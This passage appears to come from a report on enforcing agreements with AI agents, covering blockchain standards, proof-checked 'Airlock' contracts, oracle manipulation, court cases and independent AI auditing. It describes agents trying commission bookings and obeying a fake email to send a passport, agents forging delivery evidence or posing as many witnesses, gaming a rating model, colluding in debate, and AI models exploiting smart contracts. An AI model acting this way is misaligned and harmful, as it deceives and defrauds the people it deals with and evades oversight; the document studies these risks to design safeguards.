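Muttoni and Zhao (2025), in *Agent TCP/IP*, accept this limit in their design for agents that sell each other licences to data. The blockchain records who holds which licence and can take the payment when it issues one. It cannot stop the buyer from later copying the data or training a model on it in breach of the licence. Each licence therefore comes with legal terms that name the governing law and a way to settle disputes. To enforce those terms, the seller must still go to court and faces the difficulty of finding someone to sue.

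### Finding an agent and paying it

Another standard, ERC-8004, helps a buyer find an agent and judge whether to trust it. According to Singh (2026), people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the wallet company MetaMask proposed it in August 2025. RNWY, a company that publishes trust scores for agents, says the standard has been live since 29 January 2026. It has three registries, one each for agents' identities, clients' ratings, and the results of independent checks on agents' work.

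*ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a draft standard published by Ethereum, acknowledges that fake clients can still inflate an agent's ratings and that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent does what it advertises. It also lets an owner sell a registration or change the description attached to it, so a client who sees good ratings may be dealing with a different agent from the one that earned them. In the standard's discussion thread, one critic objected that it was really a registry of addresses for online services, and that calling it "Trustless Agents" overstated what it does.

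Two other standards deal with payment. With x402, named after the web's "Payment Required" error code, a website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the website sends the data. Neither side needs an account with the other. Xu points out that card companies charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out payments of a tenth of a cent. But x402 pays the seller immediately and holds nothing in escrow, so a buyer who receives worthless data has no deposit to reclaim. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign a statement of what her agent may buy, which the shop and the payment company can check. This helps show that she authorised the purchase, but not that the seller kept its promise.

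The available usage figures come from companies that sell services to this market. In early 2026, Chatwin's *ERC-8183 Explained* reported that owners had registered more than 85,000 agents under ERC-8004 and that x402 had carried more than $600 million since September 2025. RNWY now advertises more than 150,000 registered agents. One person can register many agents, and a payment may move money between two accounts with the same owner. The figures suggest real interest but are weak evidence of how many people rely on these standards to hold an agent to a bargain.

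### A proof for every action

Most of the actions people want from agents take place outside a blockchain. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to control such actions before they happen. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the money, passwords and documents the contract covers. The agent can plan freely, but it must submit each action with a mathematical proof that the agreed clauses will still hold. The Airlock carries out the action only after checking that the proof is correct.

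Their main example is a family whose AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model that both sides chose in advance.

The Airlock also holds the passport and a separate €300 for the agency's fee. When the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

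In the sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. Later, an email supposedly from the visa office tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, and the Airlock blocks it. The Airlock also blocks a request for the €300 while the visa is pending.

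The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let v be what the agent can see, C(s) mean that the clauses hold in situation s, and D(i, s, s′) mean that action i, started in situation s, could lead to situation s′, according to an agreed description of the tool. The agent must prove that

for all s and s′: if s looks like v, C(s) holds and D(i, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds.

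The situations s′ include those that arise midway through the action, and the agent must allow for anything it cannot see. It must also prove that the description covers the action. Otherwise, an action missing from the description would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ to check.

For the budget, the proof is simple arithmetic. After the agent books the first night for €900, it can prove that a second booking of up to €1,100 is safe, but not one of €1,101. The contract doesn't need a limit for each payment or a list of permitted purchases. The agent can divide the money as it likes, as long as it can prove that each step is safe.

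The situation may change while the agent is writing its proof, and the Airlock may run automatic steps in that time, such as ending the contract before the deadline. Each proof must therefore remain valid for a stated number of these steps. If more steps than that have passed, the request expires and the agent has to start again from what it can see now.

### Why a simple checker can control a capable agent

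Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is an answer. Similarly, finding a proof may take a long search, but a finished proof lists every step, and a short program can check each one against fixed rules. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language that mathematicians also use to check proofs.

Requiring an agent to prove that its actions are safe is an unusually good way for an institution to bind an agent more capable than its enforcer. The agent does the difficult work of finding a proof, and the checker can verify it without analyzing the agent's plan. A more capable agent can find proofs for a wider range of safe actions, but if the checker is sound, no agent can get it to accept a proof of a false statement.

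For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's motives. In the sample session, the Airlock doesn't detect the commission or the fake email. It checks only what each action could do, and the agent can act only through it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, regardless of which agent is inside or what it requests. Because the agent can't break a clause, the gain from breaking one disappears in the earlier formula.

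### What the guarantee rests on

The seven assumptions concern everything except the agent's character. Each could fail in the travel contract:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tool descriptions cover every possible effect | A booking site adds a fee that its description left out |
| The contract starts safely, and the Airlock's automatic steps keep the clauses | The Airlock waits too long to end the contract |
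| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes the payment amount after the proof check |
| The records match the world | The records show a room as held after the hotel has cancelled it |
| The clauses protect what the parties care about | The hotel and the flight are in different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the password to the mailbox |

Remote attestation can help with the fourth assumption by showing both sides which software is running. The second and fifth assumptions depend partly on hotels, banks and other services that never signed the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. They also propose reusable modules, so that a payment tool, for example, needs careful study only once.

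Even if all seven clauses hold, the family may be disappointed, because the clauses prevent particular harms but don't make the agent work hard or put the family first. The Airlock would let the agent spend €900 on each of the first two nights, leaving only €200 for the third. If no suitable hotel costs that little, the agent can't finish the job. The family gets back the €300 fee but has still committed €1,800 to an incomplete trip. The agent can also favour a hotel that pays the agency a commission, if it has a rating of 7 and fits the budget.

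Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics in Lean but have not tested how well the system works in practice. They acknowledge that agents may fail to find proofs in time and that writing the contract is a substantial task. Their design so far covers one agent under one contract.

### The DAO

An early smart contract did something expensive that its users did not want. In 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund without managers. Members would vote on what to fund, and the smart contract would hold and pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

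Because of a flaw in the code, the fund sent departing members their money before it reduced their balances. A member with 100 ether who made the withdrawal request ten times before the balance changed would receive 1,000. In June 2016 an attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Every computer on the network ran the code correctly, and under the fund's terms the attacker could claim to have done only what the contract allowed.

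The code also kept the stolen ether locked up for several weeks, which gave people time to respond. In July most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and continued with the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

Therefore, neither party can control a smart contract, but the people who run the network can override it. They overrode the code because the loss was enormous and affected thousands of investors. A café owner who loses $200 to a flaw in the code can't expect the same help.

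### AI agents that look for flaws

Attackers still find such flaws. In November 2025, one took more than $120 million from Balancer, a currency-trading application, by exploiting an error in how its code rounded numbers. AI agents can now carry out some of these attacks. In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models in simulation on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models successfully attacked 207.

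Some of those attacks may have appeared in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded against 56 per cent of the contracts that attackers first exploited after that data ended, and took a simulated $4.6 million. A year earlier, the figures were 2 per cent and $5,000. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, so the success rate is probably the better measure of progress.

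Xiao and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so the search would have made a profit of about 8 cents per contract. That is hardly worth an attacker's time, but the contracts held little money, and the study found that an attack's value depends mainly on how much the contract holds. If contracts holding ten times as much had flaws equally often, the same search would return about $13 per contract, still at a cost of $1.22. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

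The makers of these models have since released more capable ones. Developers can also use the models to find flaws before a contract goes live, and Xiao and colleagues urge them to do so. But attackers can keep looking after that. Once a contract holds money, developers often can't change it, or can do so only by keeping a power that the other party must trust them not to abuse. A contract that holds a deposit for a year therefore has to withstand models released after the parties signed it.

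### Who can read the contract

Anyone can inspect a published smart contract, but that helps only those who understand it. Crapis and colleagues illustrate ERC-8183 with a client who hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. Suppose she provides $10,000 and offers a fee of $20. The main contract holds the $20, while an add-on program sends the $10,000 to the agent at the start. The agent must deposit the new currency before it can submit the work. If it never submits, the deadline refund returns her $20, but none of the recovery steps in the example returns her $10,000, so the agent can keep that money without exploiting a bug.

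A programmer might notice this in a few minutes. The café owner probably wouldn't, and an agent that offered her the contract would have no reason to point it out. The contract can also favor the buyer, who chooses the add-on. If she picks one that blocks approval until the deadline, she gets a refund for work she has already received. In both cases, the party that understands the code better has the advantage. When an AI agent deals with a person, that will increasingly be the agent, especially if it also wrote the contract. Widely used templates reduce the risk, because other people have had time and reason to examine them.

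Proof-carrying contracts reduce what a person has to read. The family doesn't need to understand the agent's proofs, only three clauses that fit in a few lines. But Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a party may propose clauses that are consistent yet unexpectedly favourable to itself. They suggest using other AI agents to explain the clauses in plain language and to look for unwanted outcomes that the clauses allow, such as a trip whose bookings don't fit together. The family also has to know what counts as "spent" or "confirmed", which depends on tool descriptions that may be as hard to read as a smart contract.

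## How contract code learns facts, and where it departs from what people meant

Suppose the café owner understands the code perfectly. Her $10,000 sits in a smart contract that will pay the furniture company if her 200 chairs arrive by 1 May, and return it to her if they don't. The blockchain has no record of deliveries, so someone has to send the contract a message saying that the chairs came. Whoever controls that message decides who gets the $10,000. This is called the oracle problem. An oracle is the person, system or vote that tells a smart contract what happened outside the blockchain.

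Even a true message can lead to the wrong outcome. If the chairs arrive on 30 April but are broken, the code still works as its author wrote it and releases the money when it receives an accurate report of delivery.

### Who reports that the chairs arrived

The simplest oracle is one trusted person, such as an inspector who visits the café and signs a message to the contract. She too may gain by breaking her promise to report truthfully. If she makes a $5 profit on each of 1,000 reports a year, her business is worth $100,000 at 5 per cent interest. The company would gain up to $10,000 from a false report and could offer her most of that as a bribe. She is sure to do better by refusing only if she would have at least a one in ten chance of losing the business by lying.

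*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) describes two alternatives. A data feed copies information from an outside source, such as the courier's tracking page. It cannot be bribed, but the page shows only that a parcel arrived, not what was in it. A consensus oracle asks many people and uses the answer they agree on, sometimes paying them for agreeing. Grimmelmann points out that its software has no direct access to the truth and can only encourage agreement, in the hope that voters will find the truth easier to agree on than a lie.

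UMA, which supplies verdicts to the betting site Polymarket, starts with a bonded claim that stands unless someone disputes it within a challenge period. If someone does, holders of UMA's tokens vote, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Kleros, an online dispute system, draws a small panel of jurors by lot from people who have deposited tokens, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposit. A losing party can pay for a larger panel to hear the case again.

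A language model could also do the job by reading the delivery photos and the parties' messages. It could answer in seconds, probably for a few cents. An attacker can't sway it by buying tokens, but its answer depends on the evidence the parties give it and on the company that runs it.

### The price of a false verdict

A token vote is secure only if

X < M

where X is the value riding on the verdict and M is the cost of controlling a majority of the votes. Suppose holders usually cast 10 million tokens, worth $2 each. Buying just over half of them would cost about $10 million, so a verdict worth $8 million looks safe and one worth $12 million does not.

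The real threshold may be much lower, because the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. If their price falls by 30 per cent when people notice the attack, the attacker loses only $3 million, which is worth paying for an $8 million verdict. The same tokens also decide many disputes, so someone who controls the vote could win twenty contracts worth $1 million each in a week, even though each contract is far below the threshold. However, trying to buy half the tokens would push up their price, which would raise the threshold.

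Drawing jurors by lot helps against an attacker who holds a minority of the deposited tokens. If he holds a quarter of them and everyone else votes honestly, his chance of winning a majority is about 16 per cent on a panel of three, 7 per cent on a panel of seven and less than 2 per cent on a panel of fifteen. But if he holds 60 per cent, his chance rises with the size of the panel, from 65 per cent with three jurors to 79 per cent with fifteen.

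An attacker may not need tokens. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that costs nothing if it works. Suppose each juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $11 to any juror who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If the false answer wins, a juror earns $10 for voting falsely and nothing for voting truthfully. If it loses, a juror earns $11 for voting falsely and $10 for voting truthfully. Every juror therefore does better by voting falsely, whatever the others do. If they all do so, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The jurors must believe the promise, but the attacker can make it credible by putting the $11 payments in a smart contract.

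### The Ukraine minerals bet

In March 2025 Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), the odds of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, and the bet paid out as "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed. CryptoRank reported that users had twice proposed settling the bet as "yes" and others had disputed it. In the vote that followed, one large token holder allegedly cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all votes, according to a Discord statement relayed by ForkLog.

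These second-hand figures allow a rough test of the condition. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, holders cast 20 million in all. Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund after UMA whale swayed $500 billion Ukraine-U.S. mineral* valued the large holder's tokens at over $7 million. If those were the 5 million tokens he voted with, each was worth about $1.40, and a majority would have cost about $14 million. That is twice the total of all the bets, so the vote met the condition. Yet Polymarket acknowledged that the bet had paid out too early, according to Cryptonewz's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025).

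A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so holders of at least another 5 million tokens must also have voted "yes". Some may have thought the negotiations already amounted to an agreement. Others may have expected the large holder to win and wanted to be on the winning side. The condition gives the cost of buying a majority outright, but an attacker who can count on such voters needs far fewer tokens.

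He also needs only a small bet. Someone who spent $100,000 on "yes" at 9 cents a share would have collected about $1.1 million. If he also held $7 million in tokens, the scheme would have lost money only if their price fell by more than 14 per cent. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* records that Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but defended the voting process and refused refunds.

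It is hard to say how much of this was corruption and how much was disagreement about the word "agree". Grimmelmann argues that an oracle settles both kinds of question at once. He cites an American case in which the buyer of 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken expected young birds fit for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. If an oracle had reported on that delivery, its answer would have decided what "chicken" meant.

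Miller (2026), in *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute*, describes a later dispute in which a trader bet that the company MicroStrategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May. The trader says he lost $500,000 because Polymarket changed the settlement rules. This is one losing bettor's accusation, but if he is right, M would not have protected him, because anyone who can change the rules does not need to buy votes.

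### When the interested party is an AI

The condition assumes that unbribed voters will get the answer right. An AI agent that can fabricate evidence undermines this assumption. The furniture company's agent might forge a photo of 200 chairs on the café's terrace, a delivery note and a thank-you message from the café owner. Honest voters might then approve the payment without the attacker buying any tokens. For a vote to be secure, X must also be less than the cost of producing evidence that deceives the voters. For a photo and a delivery note, that cost could be a few dollars.

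An AI agent can also run many identities. When votes are weighted by tokens, this gives it no extra votes, since 5 million tokens count the same whether they are held in three accounts or three thousand. But it hides who is voting. Observers connected the three accounts in the Ukraine vote, and would have found it much harder to connect three thousand, each with its own history of ordinary votes. When each person has one vote, every extra identity adds a vote, so the system must check that each voter is a different human. Under either rule, the agent could pose as dozens of seemingly independent witnesses who all say they remember seeing the chairs.

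Voters might reasonably ask a language model to help them examine the evidence. If most use the same model, evidence that misleads it decides the vote, and adding voters gives no more protection.

### Code that runs as its author wrote it

Even with reliable facts, there is still the question of what the code means. Grimmelmann rejects the common claim that code, unlike prose, can have only one meaning. He argues that a program has a meaning only once programmers and users agree on how computers should run it, and that they can change that agreement. In version 2.7 of the programming language Python, for example, 3/2 gives 1, while in version 3.7 it gives 1.5. Code that used this division to split three coins between two owners would pay each owner a different amount depending on the version.

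A blockchain's users can change its rules in the same way. In 2017, Bitcoin's users could not agree on the maximum size of a block of transactions, and the blockchain split in two. A block that is valid on one chain may be invalid on the other. Such splits are rare, and Grimmelmann accepts that smart contracts may be more predictable than legal ones. More often, everyone agrees on what the code does, and the dispute is over whether the parties consented to it.

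*Quoine v B2C2*, the case about cryptocurrency sold at 250 times the market price, was a quarrel of this kind that began with a broken data feed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how three programs interacted:

1. In April 2017 the exchange, Quoine, changed some passwords without updating its own quoting program, which then could not collect prices from other exchanges. That program normally made about 98 per cent of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers.
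2. With few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two traders might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program also had too few offers from which to calculate a price. It used its fallback price, 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that were worth about 12 bitcoin. The programs had all run as coded, but the judges still had to interpret documents written in ordinary language to decide who kept the bitcoin. Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible, while a risk statement on its website stated that Quoine could cancel a trade at an "aberrant value". The court found no contract term that entitled Quoine to cancel.

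WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the majority's test covers what the programmer knew at any point from writing the program until the trades. A seller that noticed the fault and left its program running to profit from it could therefore have lost.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, had no terms of service. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, and used his inflated position as security to borrow about $110 million. Prosecutors said he never intended to repay it. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the trial judge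 later set aside the convictions for commodities fraud and market manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud.

The court threw out the first two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. The acquittal for wire fraud depended on what Eisenberg had promised. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's finding that nobody had shown that the platform's "borrow" function carried any obligation to repay. The function could just as easily have been labelled "access collateral". Eisenberg also hadn't lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it itself.

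Prosecutors appealed, arguing that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. The two sides were disputing which words, if any, were part of the bargain. The law professor Gregory Klass notes that scholars also disagree about whether a smart contract's code is comparable to a written contract.

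The ruling does not establish that everything code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not treat Mango's code as relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms. The case was also criminal, and a customer suing for her money would not have to prove a crime. Still, someone who makes a deal with an AI agent entirely in code risks finding out later that the agent made no promises.

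### Pairing prose with code

The obvious fix is to write the agreement in ordinary language as well, and to say which version prevails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a larger proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A public registry would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. Each contract would pair clauses in ordinary language with clauses that a machine can apply, and software outside the agent would check each action against them.

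The machine clause doesn't have to restate the prose. In Blycha and colleagues' example, an agent buying cinema tickets must act "as a good agent". No one can turn that standard into code, so the parties pair it with a coded rule that the agent must check in five times a day for instructions and buy no tickets if nobody answers. The rule governs what the agent may do while it is working. In a later dispute about the parties' rights, the prose prevails unless they have agreed otherwise.

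Suppose the café owner's contract requires the company to deliver the chairs "in good condition", but its code releases the $10,000 when the courier reports delivery. If the chairs arrive in pieces, the code still pays the company. The written terms entitle the owner to the money, but she now has to sue for it, which escrow was meant to spare her. If the code had wrongly returned the money to her, the company would have to sue instead. In both cases, the written terms strengthen the legal claim of the party left without the money but don't give that party control of it.

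The parties can narrow this gap by having a person or a language model judge each action against the contract's prose before it happens. If the photos show broken chairs, this evaluator can refer the payment to a responsible person for a decision. Under AULA, a machine-learning component can block or delay an action but cannot approve one that the rules forbid, so an agent that deceives the component is still bound by the machine clauses. However, the evaluator has to catch the problem in time, using evidence that the company may have supplied.

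AULA remains a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a threat model among their open questions. They cite a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put fixed rules around four language models that gave public-sector advice. All four models improved across about 12,600 scored responses. But the rules governed single answers, with no second party trying to get around them, and the study excluded AI agents from its recommendations.

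### A model whose verdict counts as the truth

Proof-carrying contracts require an agent to prove that each action respects the agreed clauses, but no formula can show whether a hotel suits a family. For vague terms like this, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, whose verdict the contract treats as true. In the family's travel contract, such an expert rates the hotels from photos and reviews.

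This makes the clause enforceable by changing what it guarantees. The family wanted a suitable hotel and gets one that the model rated 7 or higher. If the model gives 8 to a hotel above a nightclub, the agent can validly prove that the booking is allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

The expert is an oracle, and fixing it in advance stops either side from replacing it with one that favours them. Because the system records each rating, asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence gives the same answer. But the travel agency also knows from the start which model and prompt will produce the rating, so it can run its own copy and try out different photos and reviews. If each new set has a 2 per cent chance of getting an unsuitable hotel a 7, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about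 64 per cent. A partner hotel could then publish the successful set before the agent asks for the official rating.

A more capable agent cannot get a sound proof checker to accept a false proof, but it can probably find more convincing photos. The family could reduce the risk by taking evidence only from sources that the agency and its hotels cannot edit, or by requiring several different models to agree. Either change would make deception harder, but the family would still be relying on a judge that can be wrong.

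The damage is limited when other clauses do not depend on the expert. Even if the agency completely deceives the model, the limits on the family's budget and passport still hold. A contract for thorough research has no such protection if payment depends only on the expert's opinion of the finished report.

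## Auditors and verifier systems that check AI for humans

Someone who cannot judge an AI agent can rely on someone who can. The café owner has never inspected the brakes of a lift, but she rides in lifts because an inspector has. For an AI agent, the same arrangement takes four steps:

1. The provider gives an auditor access. He needs the model, instructions and tools that customers will actually deal with, and records that nobody has edited.
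2. The auditor tests the agent. He needs enough skill to find a fault, and the agent must behave in the tests as it will afterwards.
3. The auditor issues a certificate. He must have no reason to misreport what he found.
4. The café owner acts on the certificate. She has to know that it covers the promise she cares about and that the agent in front of her is the one he tested.

If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about two times in three.

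### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor promises to report truthfully, and the condition g ≤ p(S + V) applies to him too. Suppose an AI company pays him $1 million a year, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will replace him next year if he reports a failure. Reporting the failure then costs him $500,000 on average. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost him $3 million, lying costs him only $300,000 on average.

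Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose his licence for a false report. Despite these rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

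For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

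Auditors at these plants were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not assigned at random. The repeat visits also make habitual lying risky. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a recheck, but one who falsifies ten has an 11 per cent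 chance that none is rechecked, if the engineers select each reading independently.

### Who chooses and pays for AI auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the first result. Six employees of the nonprofit METR have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with more limited access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

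Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it also chose the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly, while nonprofits would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose consulting work by publishing an unwelcome finding, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose a plant's business. METR has no fee at stake, but it needs Anthropic's permission to stay.

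UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But banks don't choose their inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

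OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

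Evaluators also need AI company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents. The developer then publishes the report with its own redactions. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety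 Law* (2026) notes that the similar California and New York laws do not require independent audits.

The café owner would learn little about her chairs from an Illinois audit. The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own published plan for catastrophic risks. The act defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could pass even if its sales agent cheated on every refund. The café owner also could not sue under the act, which creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

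Under California's SB 813, the state will designate organisations that have shown they can assess AI risks. Companies may choose whether to hire one, at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but does not settle the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors who check compliance with state law to join a public register by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars this only during the audit.

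In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva reports that funding and access remained open questions.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits use their own funds |
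| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | No settled public rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result |
| California SB 813 | The company that wants an audit | Usually that company, whatever the result |
| California AB 1405 | No rule in the official summary | No rule in the official summary |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open |

A fixed fee stops a company from paying more for a good report, but the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. California's register and conflict-of-interest rules resemble the safeguards Gujarat had when 29 per cent of its audits were false. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the government license auditors, but developers would still hire them. None of these arrangements has a neutral body assign the auditor or a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

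Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model the first team saw, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because so few organisations have the skill to audit an advanced model.

### How a weak verifier can check a stronger system

An honest auditor may still be less capable than the agent. But even a short program can check a proof it could never have found, as in the travel contract that makes an agent prove each action safe. Sometimes a verifier doesn't need a full proof, because it can ask questions that a dishonest agent could answer correctly only by luck.

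Suppose a colour-blind auditor holds two balls that look identical to him, and an agent claims that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the agent whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the agent can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

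Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in 1985. Adi Shamir later proved that a fast verifier can use them to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take the verifier longer than the age of the universe. However, the problem must be stated in exact mathematical terms, and nobody has done that for "this agent will treat customers fairly".

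Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, replaces some of the mathematics with a second AI system that looks for mistakes. Suppose an agent claims to have refunded 1,024 customers a total of $51,200, and the auditor has time to look up only one payment. If a rival system disputes the total, the agent must state a separate total for each half of the customers, and the rival picks the half it considers wrong. They keep halving the group this way until, after ten rounds, one payment is left, which the auditor looks up at the bank. If the original total was false, the total for at least one half must be false at every stage, so an honest rival can always lead the auditor to an error.

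This depends on the rival finding and exposing the error. Two copies of one model might share a blind spot or collude to mislead the auditor. Many disputes also cannot be settled by looking up a fact. Even so, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped human judges answer questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60 per cent without help.

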